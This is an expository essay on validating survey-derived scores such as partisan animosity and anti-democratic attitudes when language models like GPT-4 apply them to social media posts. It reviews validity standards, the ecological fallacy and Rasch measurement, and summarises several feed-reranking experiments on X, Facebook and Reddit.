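The rules that Jia and colleagues derived from a survey give each post several ratings with plain names. A moderator who sees a 3 for partisan animosity and a 1 for partisan violence knows what each rating is supposed to describe and can dispute either one. A moderator can't do this with Perspective's main score or a Community Notes intercept.

The total loses most of that information. With eight ratings from 1 to 3, 784 different combinations add up to 14. One post might reach 14 with six 2s, for mild signs of six attitudes, and another with three 3s, for strong signs of only three. The sum also counts a step from 1 to 2 on social distrust the same as that step on partisan violence. A platform can avoid these problems by showing all eight ratings, but GPT-4 generally matched the annotators less well on those than on the total.

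GPT-4 also gave a written reason for each rating, but that reason may not show how it reached the rating. The prompt asked for the rating first, and a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so GPT-4 had already given the rating when it began writing the reason. The reason can still be accurate, because the same features of the post may have influenced both, but it could also be a plausible justification for a rating that had other causes.

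If researchers asked GPT-4 for its reason first, the reason could influence the rating, but it might not. A better check is to change the post. If GPT-4 gives name-calling as its reason for a 3, researchers can remove the name-calling and see whether the rating falls. Yue and Vance did something similar when they replaced "you" with "they" and a toxic label disappeared.

Jia and colleagues published their prompts, the temperature and the exact model version, gpt-4-0314, which is more detail than any user of Perspective could publish. But the ratings can still vary from run to run, and if OpenAI withdraws that version, nobody outside the company can rerun them.

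Using the old prompts with a newer model creates a new measure, as the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed. Researchers can test a replacement model on the posts people rated by hand, because those ratings don't depend on OpenAI. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and fully disclosing the prompts and settings. A saved copy of such a model would let others repeat the ratings, even if the ratings are wrong.

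### The same word for different quantities

The familiar word "toxicity" can make a score seem clearer than it is. *The Constant in HATE* uses two methods to label Reddit comments as toxic. Perspective scores them under Jigsaw's definition, while the prompt for GPT-4 also counts propaganda as toxic. Post A, the polite call to ignore the other party's judges, could therefore count as harmless under Perspective and toxic under the GPT-4 prompt.

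The meaning of "partisan animosity" changes even more when the term is applied to a post instead of a person. A survey respondent's score is a position on a reversed feeling thermometer, so the average of 68.1 in the Voelkel megastudy corresponds to a warmth of about 32 out of 100 toward the other party's supporters. A post is rated from 1 to 3. It gets a 3 if it contains both name-calling and emotion, and a 2 if it contains only one of them. A 3 doesn't correspond to any level of warmth, and it may not even describe the author's feelings, since a reporter who quotes a politician's insults could get the same rating as the politician.

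Jia and colleagues use the same term for ratings of posts and for people's thermometer answers. Their claim that a feed with less hostile posts reduced partisan animosity is not circular, because it connects the ratings to the answers, but readers have to notice that the two numbers measure different things.

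## Which validity evidence carries over from people to posts

A moderator may trust a rating called "partisan animosity" because social scientists have validated a survey measure with the same name. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guide to judging tests, provides criteria for deciding whether that trust is justified. Three professional bodies have published it jointly since 1966 and made the 2014 edition free to read in 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

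In the Standards, validity is a property of how scores are interpreted for a particular use, so it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test". A mathematics test that places pupils in the right course may be a poor way to evaluate their teachers. Voelkel's team used survey answers to compare treatments, whereas Jia's team used ratings of posts to rank a feed. Under the Standards, anyone who puts a test to a new use must justify that use, and a change that alters what the test measures requires new evidence.

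The Standards describe five kinds of evidence. Researchers don't need all five for every claim, but strong evidence of one kind can't make up for a missing part of the argument.

| Evidence | For an attitude scale | What survives for posts | What researchers must collect again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover the attitude | Definitions and a list of topics | Whether the rules cover the ways a post can express or promote it |
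| Response process | People understand the questions and answer about themselves | Very little | How people and models arrive at their ratings |
| Internal structure | Answers go together as the theory predicts | A hypothesis | Which ratings go together across posts |
| Relations to other variables | Scores relate to other measures as expected | Ideas for what to compare | Links to authors' attitudes, readers' reactions and other ratings |
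| Consequences of use | Using the scores brings the promised benefit | Survey questions for measuring the outcome | What happens when a platform acts on the ratings |

### Definitions carry over best

The survey Jia and colleagues gave participants covers four undemocratic practices by a political party: reducing the number of polling stations where its opponents are strong, ignoring rulings by judges the other party appointed, prosecuting journalists who accuse its politicians without revealing sources, and rejecting elections it loses. The list is also useful for rating posts, because a moderator can point to the practice a post supports. Post A, the polite call to ignore the other party's judges, matches the second practice almost exactly.

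But a list written for people describing themselves can leave out things that matter in a post. Voelkel and colleagues found that correcting misperceptions of rival partisans' views was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices, so posts that spread such misperceptions may increase that support. Suppose someone calmly and falsely writes, "Most people in the other party would happily cancel the next election." The author hasn't supported any practice on the list. Under Jia's rules, the post might count as one-sided or likely to reduce trust, but none of the features covers false beliefs about what opponents want.

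The Standards' term for such a gap is "construct underrepresentation". The opposite fault, "construct-irrelevant variance", occurs when something outside the construct affects the score. Tone has this effect if a rule meant to detect undemocratic practices rates angry posts higher regardless of what their authors propose.

Evidence about response processes hardly carries over, because survey respondents consult their own opinions, while raters interpret someone else's words. Interviews showing that respondents understand a question are not evidence that raters apply a rule correctly.

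Raters' judgments need separate validity evidence. The Standards give the example of judges who score an essay's content and shouldn't let the handwriting influence them. Tone can similarly influence how raters score posts. Researchers could write calm and angry versions of each political proposal, then check whether the rating for undemocratic practices stays the same. Jia's rules would often fail this check because they count emotion.

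Writing a post also differs from answering a survey. An author may exaggerate to please followers, and some authors, such as government departments, have no attitudes to measure and couldn't fill in the Voelkel questionnaire. Jia and colleagues took their posts from Facebook pages in categories that included political parties and government organisations.

### When two ratings add up to something

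Jia's democratic attitude score adds answers together, which is a reasonable way to measure one underlying attitude if people who score high on one part tend to score high on the others. That pattern can hold for people but not for posts, as this invented example shows.

| | 100 people | 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| High on animosity and distrust | 40 | 5 |
| High on animosity only | 10 | 20 |
| High on distrust only | 10 | 20 |
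| Low on both | 40 | 55 |

The phi coefficient measures how strongly two yes-or-no qualities go together. If a is the number high on both, b and c are the numbers high on only one, and d is the number low on both:

φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Of the 50 people high on animosity, 40 are also high on distrust, and φ is (1,600 − 100) ÷ 2,500, or 0.6. Only 5 of the 25 posts high on animosity are also high on distrust, slightly fewer than expected by chance. For the posts, φ is (275 − 400) ÷ 1,875, or about −0.07.

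Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the parts of a score are with each other. (Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters.) With two parts that vary equally, it is 2φ ÷ (1 + φ), which gives 0.75 for the people and −0.14 for the posts. Jia and colleagues report 0.76 for their participants' answers to the four questions about undemocratic practices. The people's sum is a fair measure of some general hostility. Nearly all the posts with a sum above zero have only one of the two qualities, so the same total combines two largely unrelated kinds of post.

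A platform could still add the two ratings if it regards what they measure as separate harms, since harms can be added even if they never occur together. But the platform would then have to defend the weight it gives each harm, and a correlation among survey respondents doesn't show whether a distrustful post is as bad as a hostile one.

A rubric can also create a correlation between the qualities it scores. Suppose 40 of the 100 posts are angry: 20 of those low on both qualities, 10 of those high on animosity alone and 10 of those high on distrust alone. If the rules count anger as a sign of both qualities, 45 posts now score high on both, 10 on each alone and 35 on neither. Phi rises from −0.07 to 0.60, although no post has changed. The same could happen with Jia's rules for social distrust and opposition to bipartisanship, which list the same features.

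Even for people, little evidence supports adding up all eight variables. The megastudy's mixed results suggest that they don't all measure one attitude. UIC, whose researchers made one of the most successful treatments, reports that only five of the 25 treatments reduced all three of animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for violence. That could be partly because some survey measures shift more easily than others.

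### Robinson's warning about states and people

A correlation can change when the unit of analysis changes. Robinson's classic 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, demonstrated this by comparing correlations across people with correlations across places in the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate and 3.1% of the native-born, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation of 0.118. But the share of foreign-born residents and the share of illiterate residents had a correlation of −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across nine larger regions.

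The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where few native-born people were illiterate. Both correlations are correct, but one describes states and the other describes people. Anyone who used the state correlation to describe immigrants would get even the direction of the relationship wrong. This kind of inference from groups to individuals later became known as the ecological fallacy.

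Robinson wrote about groups of people, but his mathematics also fits posts grouped by author. Rearranged, his equation is:

r = η₁η₂r_B + √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) r_W

- r is the correlation between animosity and distrust across all posts.
- r_B is the correlation between authors' average ratings, weighted by how much each author posts.
- r_W is the average correlation among posts by the same author.
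- η₁² and η₂² are the shares of the variation in each rating that lie between authors.

Suppose authors' averages correlate at 0.6, as the questionnaire answers did, but authors account for only 10% of the variation in each rating. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. If posts by the same author correlate at −0.14, the second term is about −0.13 and the correlation across all posts is −0.07. This could easily happen because a short post usually makes one point, so somebody with both attitudes might insult the other party in one post and complain about untrustworthy strangers in another.

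Robinson concluded that correlations for groups can't substitute for correlations for individuals. Later multilevel theory treats both as worth studying. In *A Framework for Conducting Multi-Level Construct Validation*, Chen, Mathieu and Bliese (2004) recommend that researchers define a construct and gather evidence for it at each level. The data on people in the invented example give researchers a reason to check whether animosity and distrust go together in posts, but they have to measure the posts to find out.

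The equation doesn't cover readers. If a rating is supposed to predict what a post would promote in its audience, showing that it perfectly matches the author's attitudes doesn't test that prediction. A cynical author, for example, can promote an attitude he doesn't hold.

### Comparing questionnaires with people's own words

Researchers can test whether an attitude shows in language by asking people to complete a questionnaire and then analysing what the same people write. For *Moral Concerns Are Differentially Observable in Language*, Brendan Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) collected 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 people who had answered questions about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The concerns were detectable in people's language, but to very different degrees. Across several methods of text analysis, purity was the easiest to detect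 and fairness the hardest.

A questionnaire can therefore measure a concern that barely shows in what people write. The eight variables in the Voelkel scale may also differ in how much they show in posts. Someone who avoids friends from the other party may never post about it. Kennedy's team also had an average of about 40 updates per person, which together can reveal a tendency that no single update shows, while a feed ranker has to judge one post at a time.

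Another method, contextualized construct representation, stays closer to the original questions. Atari, Omrani and Dehghani introduced it in a 2023 paper of that name. A language model turns each questionnaire item and each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software then calculates how similar the text is to each item, usually with the cosine of the angle between their lists, and averages the results. Researchers don't have to invent features such as name-calling, and they can switch to a different questionnaire without labelling new training data.

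A post can be similar to a survey question without agreeing with it. Post A should score very close to the survey item about court rulings, but so might a post that reads "Governors must never ignore rulings by judges the other party appointed," because it has the same topic and most of the same words. Models of this kind often represent topic better than stance. Before using such scores to rank political posts, researchers should test them on pairs of posts that take opposite sides on the same question.

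Comparison with other ratings can also provide validity evidence. Ratings of anti-democratic content should agree with the independent judgements of people who study democracy (convergent evidence) and agree less with toxicity scores (discriminant evidence). If the ratings and the toxicity scores put posts in nearly the same order, the label "anti-democratic" adds little, whatever the source questionnaire measures in people.

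### When specialists dispute the scale

Disputes about a scale also carry over when it is borrowed. One of the eight variables is support for partisan violence, and political scientists disagree about how to measure that in people. Between 8% and 40% of Americans appeared to support such violence in earlier surveys. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) attribute much of this apparent support to measurement error. Their main comparison, quoted in an interview with Westwood (*Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*), is between the median of existing estimates, 18.5%, and the median of their own, 2.9%.

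Careless answers are one cause of the inflated estimates. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that the earlier surveys offered no "I don't know" option and counted four of the five possible answers as accepting violence, so someone answering at random had an 80% chance of appearing to accept it. Suppose a fifth of respondents answer at random and 2.9% of the others really support violence. The survey would report 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 2.9%, or 18.3%. The one-fifth is an invented figure, but it shows that a minority of careless respondents can greatly inflate the result.

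Random answers can also produce a false internal structure. Suppose two attitudes that nobody holds are each measured with a question of this type. If a fifth of respondents answer both questions at random and everyone else rejects both attitudes, 16% will seem to hold each attitude and 12.8% will seem to hold both. The correlation between the two (phi) is then 0.76. A researcher could mistake this for strong evidence that the attitudes have a common cause, although the correlation comes entirely from inattentive respondents.

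Researchers whose earlier work the paper criticised replied that both sides' tests linked violent views to partisan contexts, so general aggressiveness can't be the whole explanation. They also welcomed new measures. Their point could be right even if far fewer people support violence than the older surveys suggested. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey by Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University that used AI to ask people about their answers in more depth. Far fewer of them endorsed political violence than in recent polls, one of which found that 24% thought it was justified in some instances.

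Careless survey respondents can't directly corrupt GPT-4's rating of a post, but the question of what counts as partisan violence still applies. Jia's prompt includes intimidating messages and online harassment of opponents along with physical force, so a platform that adopts it takes a position on what "violence" means. Careless answers also matter when researchers use the survey to evaluate a feed, because they can hide a real change or make a small group of supporters look large.

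### The case for borrowing

The questionnaire is still useful despite these problems. A team that starts from an established scale inherits definitions that specialists have used, criticised and revised, so it doesn't have to come up with its own definition of "undemocratic" in a hurry. Outsiders can compare the team's rules with the published questions and object to particular changes. Jigsaw's short definition of toxicity gave them much less detail to examine.

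The scale also covers more than rudeness. A toxicity classifier won't necessarily flag a polite proposal to close polling stations in the other party's strongholds, but a rubric based on the Voelkel scale can name it explicitly. Jia's first set of rules handled such posts badly, although the survey itself covered the topic.

A platform can also use the source questions to measure success. If it changes its feed to reduce partisan animosity, it can ask users the same thermometer question that researchers use and compare their answers with those of users who kept the old feed. A team that lowers toxicity scores needs another measure to learn whether anyone is better off. Jia and colleagues asked participants about only two of the eight variables in their feed score, partisan animosity and undemocratic practices.

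Experiments with users supply evidence about consequences, which is easy to overinterpret. The Standards discuss a school district that uses a test to decide which children are ready for kindergarten. The test may correctly predict how children will perform, but the children it keeps out might be the ones who would benefit most from attending. The claim that the test measures readiness is therefore separate from the claim that using it helps children. Likewise, a feed may reduce animosity because it contains fewer insults. The reduction would be a good reason to consider using the feed, but it wouldn't show that the ratings identify hostility to democracy.

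### Measuring the comment itself

Researchers can avoid the step from people to posts by designing their measure for posts from the start. Chris Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this in *Constructing Interval Variables via Faceted Rasch Measurement and Multitask Deep Learning*, where they set out to measure hate speech on a scale from supportive comments to calls for genocide. About 11,000 American crowdworkers labelled 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They answered several questions about each comment, including whether it was respectful, insulted or dehumanised a group, or called for violence.

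A Rasch model combines the answers. Psychologists developed models of this kind for examinations, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the comment takes the pupil's place. A simplified version with yes-or-no answers is:

probability of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ − α))

In this formula, θ is the comment's level of hatefulness, δ is how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to answer yes to the question, and α is the rater's reluctance to answer yes. Suppose θ is 1 for a comment, δ is −1 for "Is it insulting?" and δ is 3 for "Does it call for violence?" A rater with an α of 0 has an 88% chance of answering yes to the first question and a 12% chance for the second. For a more reluctant rater, with an α of 1, the chances are 73% and 5%. The model can give the comment the same θ whichever of them rated it, provided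 it has enough data on each rater's other answers.

Evidence about internal structure now comes from ratings of comments. If the questions are ordered by severity, raters who say that a comment calls for genocide should nearly always say that it is disrespectful too, while many comments should be rated disrespectful but nothing worse. Researchers can revise or remove questions that don't fit this order. They can also identify raters whose answers follow no consistent pattern, which is evidence about response processes. Kennedy's team then trained a neural network to predict the answer to each question as well as the overall score, so a moderator can see what a high score consists of.

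The model assumes that a strict rater sees every comment as somewhat more hateful, and it subtracts the difference. Kumar's survey of toxicity ratings found disagreements that a single adjustment may not capture. If members of a targeted group rate a comment as more hateful because they recognise a coded insult that others miss, they aren't being stricter in general, and a model that averages their answers with the others' may lose that information. Researchers can test for this by checking whether a question or a comment works differently for different groups of raters. The scale also doesn't measure how hateful comments affect the people who read them, which again requires evidence from readers.

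Researchers could combine this method with a borrowed survey. The Voelkel questions could supply a first draft of the questions to ask about each post, such as whether its author proposes ignoring a court, closing polling stations, prosecuting journalists or rejecting an election result. Separate questions could cover insults and false claims about opponents. Many raters would answer all the questions for a large sample of posts, including polite ones like Post A, and the researchers would use the answers to see which questions belong on one scale. If insults and attacks on the courts turned out to be unrelated, the platform would get a separate score for each instead of a misleading total.

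## What happened to users when feeds were ranked by these scores

A score with weak validity evidence may still improve a feed. To test this, researchers randomly assign users to either a feed ranked by the score or an ordinary feed. If the groups then differ clearly, the ranking is probably the cause.

### Seven minutes with a mock feed

Jia and colleagues ran the first of their two feed experiments in March 2023, with 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. They built PolitiFeed, a website that looked like a social media feed and contained real political posts from Facebook. Participants read 60 posts, which took about seven minutes on average, and then rated the other party on the reversed feeling thermometer, where a higher number means more animosity.

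One feed put the posts with the most likes, comments and shares first, as an engagement-based platform might. The downranking feed moved a post toward the bottom if the two annotators had given it a high anti-democratic score. Other groups saw feeds that put the newest posts first, balanced liberal and conservative content, replaced high-scoring posts, or covered high-scoring posts with warnings. One group saw no feed.

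| Group | Animosity compared with the engagement feed (degrees) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | below 0.001 |
| Downranking | −4.97 | 0.02 |
| Chronological | −4.82 | 0.02 |
| Replacement | −4.48 | 0.04 |
| Warnings | −3.21 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | −0.95 | 0.65 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions had the same effect. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For downranking, d was 0.25, which is usually considered small.

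People who saw no feed had the least animosity. Readers of the engagement feed were about 8 degrees more hostile than they were, and downranking avoided roughly 60% of that increase. The chronological feed did about as well, differing from downranking by only 0.17 degrees, and it needs no survey, annotators or language model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may be the main danger. They still see a use for their method, because platforms may not want to give up choosing what to show.

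The p-values in the table appear not to be adjusted for multiple comparisons. The researchers compared 21 pairs of groups, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0024. Having no feed would still differ significantly from the engagement feed, but downranking would not. That standard is harsh because the researchers had predicted some of the differences in advance. Their second experiment provides better evidence.

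In June 2023, 558 new participants saw either the engagement feed, the downranking feed based on human ratings, or a downranking feed based on GPT-4's ratings. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the human ratings and 69.3 with GPT-4's. Both differences from the engagement feed were significant after correction. This experiment had no chronological feed, so it couldn't retest whether downranking does better than showing the newest posts first.

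### Why support for undemocratic practices didn't move

None of the feeds in the first experiment changed participants' support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers didn't try to replicate this result in the second. They point out that such support also proved harder to change than animosity in the Voelkel megastudy. Participants' average support was only 15.6 out of 100, which left little room for a reduction.

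Another possible reason is that the feeds contained hardly any posts like A, the polite call to ignore the other party's judges. The annotators had found no support for undemocratic practices in 99% of the posts used to test GPT-4, and the feeds may have been similar. The experiment therefore can't show whether hiding such posts would make users more supportive of democratic rules.

Jia and colleagues also concluded that the reduction in animosity came mainly from weak partisans. The evidence for this is thin for downranking in the first experiment, because the effects were nearly the same in weak partisans (d = 0.29) and strong ones (d = 0.22), although only the first was significant. The difference was larger for the replacement feed (d = 0.42 for weak partisans and 0.14 for strong ones). These analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance.

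Democrats were more satisfied with the downranking feed than with the engagement feed, and Republicans were about equally satisfied with both. The researchers found no significant difference in reading time, but they had asked participants to read 60 posts, so participants were less free to leave than ordinary users.

### A week of changes on X

In the next experiment, Piccardi and colleagues changed people's own feeds. They recruited X users in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and could reorder it before they saw it. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days, and the treatment then ran for seven.

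The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, the extension moved down AAPA posts, meaning those that showed at least four of the eight attitudes. In the other, with 529 participants, it added AAPA posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's political side.

Participants who saw fewer AAPA posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The direction is fairly clear, but the true effects could be tiny or nearly twice as large as the estimates.

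The two effects went in opposite directions, and together they are better evidence than either would be alone. They are also surprisingly similar in size, given that the first treatment cut exposure to AAPA posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. Perhaps an unfamiliar hostile post affects people more than one from an account they already follow, or perhaps the similarity is a coincidence, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell which.

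Changes in warmth were slightly larger in short surveys that participants answered inside the feed. Warmth rose by 3.24 degrees when people saw fewer AAPA posts and fell by 2.56 degrees when they saw more. On scales from 0 to 100, anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 with fewer AAPA posts, and both rose by similar amounts with more. Calm and excitement didn't change. There was no significant effect on emotions in the survey at the end, so the effects on anger and sadness probably passed quickly.

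About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

### Which of the eight attitudes mattered

In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues checked whether the kinds of AAPA posts people saw predicted how they felt at the end. Three of the eight kinds predicted colder feelings toward the other party: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of politicized facts.

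The analysis found no effect for support for undemocratic practices, partisan violence or undemocratic candidates, the variables that most clearly concern democracy. Posts of this kind may be too rare for an effect to show up, so the analysis doesn't prove that they are harmless. But it suggests that the experiment mostly tested what happens when people see less political content that is hostile and one-sided.

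Moving AAPA posts down probably also reduced the number of political posts, the anger and the insults near the top of the feed. In the second experiment, treated users got an extra political post, while control users got no extra post. Neither experiment had a group in which the extension moved an equal number of other political posts, or of toxic posts. The results therefore can't show whether the eight survey variables identified the harmful posts any better than a toxicity classifier would have.

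### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested five feeds at once from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their main sample has 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group. Three of the feeds won a competition among research teams. The organisers added the other two, which use Jigsaw's bridging classifiers, with partial funding from Jigsaw.

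The main outcome was an index of affective polarization that combines thermometer ratings of both parties with answers about how comfortable people would be having friends from each. Across all five feeds, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The gap between treated participants' thermometer ratings of the two parties also shrank by 1.48 degrees relative to the control group, but this change was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

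Stray and colleagues describe the change in the gap as reversing about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. That comparison makes the effect on an individual sound larger than it was. The average gap was about 40 degrees, and the feeds narrowed it by less than 4%.

Stray and colleagues also call their result similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. Piccardi's figure is a change in warmth toward the other party. Stray's gap can also shrink if people cool toward their own party, and the estimates suggest that this cooling accounted for about half of the change. If so, warmth toward the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees. Some people would also welcome less attachment to parties.

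The table shows the results for each feed. An asterisk marks an effect significant at the 5% level. The experience index combines reports of useful or meaningful experiences on the platforms with reports of harmful ones, and lower values mean worse experiences.

| Feed | Polarization (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
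| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.068* |

Only two feeds reduced polarization significantly on their own. One, Add News, inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings and used neither kind of score compared here. The other was Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, the Jigsaw feed that also ranked posts with negative attributes lower. Half of the negative weight went to toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack, and the other half to qualities such as fearmongering and stereotyping.

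*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, concedes that the experiment was too small to tell the five feeds apart. The confidence interval for Diverse Approval, for example, runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, which includes the effect of the most successful feed. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that toxicity scores work and cross-group approval doesn't.

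Diverse Approval was also a weak test of its idea, because it used a language model's guesses instead of real approval. It started on X and Reddit a month after the two Jigsaw feeds, and on Facebook two weeks after that. More people answered the survey in the week before the election than the January survey, but by then the feed had been running on Facebook for little more than a week. The late start can't be the whole explanation, because Add News started on the same dates.

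### Most other outcomes stayed the same

Stray and colleagues found no significant overall effect on empathy for the other party, well-being, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much opponents support it. News knowledge didn't improve either, even in the group that received extra news. The surveys inside the feeds, which relatively few people answered, showed no significant effects, unlike those in the experiment on X. The researchers did find a small increase in general trust in other people.

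Participants' reported experiences became slightly worse overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The feed that reduced polarization the most also worsened reported experiences the most. Stray and colleagues suggest that people can find it unpleasant to read negative news or posts that contradict their beliefs. These feeds also showed people posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow.

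Many participants dropped out. Over 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the main sample, and 3,739 completed the last survey. Dropout rates were similar in all groups, so dropout probably didn't create a false effect, but people who keep the extension for months may differ from other users. Participants also leaned Democratic and used social media on a computer at least some of the time.

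The effect might well be larger if a platform adopted such a feed. The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place, and this almost certainly weakened the measured effect. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking. Both changes are plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test for them.

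The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also argues that a small effect matters if it lasts. Quizzes, conversations and other brief treatments reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effect wears off, whereas a platform can keep a feed running indefinitely. By the last survey, participants had used the new feeds for three to four months, so the feeds' effect wasn't just a reaction to novelty. The experiment didn't measure whether it would keep growing.

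### Did people leave?

Platforms are unlikely to adopt a feed that drives users away, which gives them a reason to worry about hiding toxic posts. In a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, cited by Stray and colleagues, people spent less time on the sites when toxic posts were hidden. This is strong evidence that toxic content can hold people's attention, but it doesn't show how hiding that content affects their feelings toward the other party.

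Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, reposts or likes. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but AAPA posts got no more than milder political ones. If that holds more widely, a platform could demote AAPA posts with little loss of engagement, as long as it showed other political posts in their place.

Stray and colleagues report in their abstract that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures are supposed to be averages across all five feeds, but they almost exactly match the paper's separate results for the two Jigsaw feeds. A simple average of the five individual effects gives −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13 minutes. The abstract's figures may therefore describe mainly the Jigsaw feeds. They also leave out a large difference between feeds on X, where Diverse Approval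 reduced use by about 17% and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic increased it by about 16%.

The increase in use on X suggests that less toxicity doesn't always mean less use. But that feed reordered toxic posts instead of hiding them, and it also promoted constructive posts. Either difference could explain the result. The researchers say they don't know why use tended to rise on X and fall on Facebook.

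### Approval from real liberals and conservatives

A study by researchers in Copenhagen, Dresden and Berlin comes closer to a fair test of cross-group approval because it used people's actual votes. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading a feed of three posts.

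Some participants saw posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of. Others saw posts with the most reactions, posts that their own political side liked, random posts, or posts that the researchers expected to make a group's judgements more accurate. Posts approved by both sides increased consensus between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Posts liked by the reader's own side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, although readers found these posts more insightful.

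This is encouraging evidence for cross-group approval, but it concerns beliefs, and people can agree more about social media regulation while still disliking each other. Three posts is also very little exposure. The accuracy feed improved factual judgements compared with random and engagement ranking, which suggests that a platform may have to choose its score according to the outcome it wants.

### Why the effects can't be ranked

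| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Change to the feed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, first | 1,380 | Mock feed, about 7 minutes | Downrank posts that annotators scored as anti-democratic | Animosity 4.97 degrees lower than with engagement ranking, but no lower than with a chronological feed |
| Jia and colleagues, second | 558 | Mock feed, one session | The same, with GPT-4's scores | Animosity 5.50 degrees lower than with engagement ranking |
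| Piccardi and colleagues, less AAPA | 727 | X, 7 days | Downrank AAPA posts | 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more AAPA | 529 | X, 7 days | Add AAPA posts | 2.48 degrees colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Facebook, Reddit and X, six months | Five feeds, none based on an attitude scale | Polarization index 0.027 standard deviations lower |
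| University of Copenhagen | 1,000, plus 500 who voted on posts | Three posts | Show posts that both sides approved of | More consensus in some cases |

Scores based on an attitude scale produced the largest effects on feelings toward the other party, but those experiments changed people's feeds for a week at most, whereas Stray and colleagues changed them for months. PolitiFeed contained only political content, and participants reported their feelings immediately after reading. In the experiment on X, at least 5% of the posts in everyone's feed were political. Stray and colleagues had no such requirement and measured attitudes over months. Their effects may have been smaller because the treatment was more diluted, not because content-native scores work less well.

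The studies also used different comparison feeds. Jia's largest contrasts are with a feed sorted by total engagement, which is cruder than a real platform's ranking. On PolitiFeed, a chronological feed did as well as downranking, but large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election found that switching to a chronological feed had no effect on polarization. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Gauthier and colleagues, which Stray and colleagues cite, found the same for X. If demoting AAPA posts helps on X and chronological ranking doesn't, the borrowed scale may offer a benefit that chronological ranking lacks, but this comparison is indirect because the studies had different users and methods.

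None of the experiments in the table directly compares a feed based on an attitude scale with one based on toxicity or cross-group approval. Such an experiment would have to be very large to detect a difference of 0.031 standard deviations, the gap between the "Diverse Approval" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" feeds. Judging by the standard errors that Stray and colleagues report, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 4,600 people per feed, compared with about 1,400 per feed in their study.

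### Useful scores and valid scores

An experiment can show that ranking by a score is useful, meaning that it changes an outcome people care about, without showing that the score is valid. Suppose a platform demotes posts with a lot of exclamation marks. Post B, the insulting demand that opponents accept the vote count, ends with three and would move down, while Post A has none. If such posts tend to be angry, and anger makes readers hostile, demoting them might well reduce partisan animosity, even though the number of exclamation marks isn't a measure of anti-democratic attitudes.

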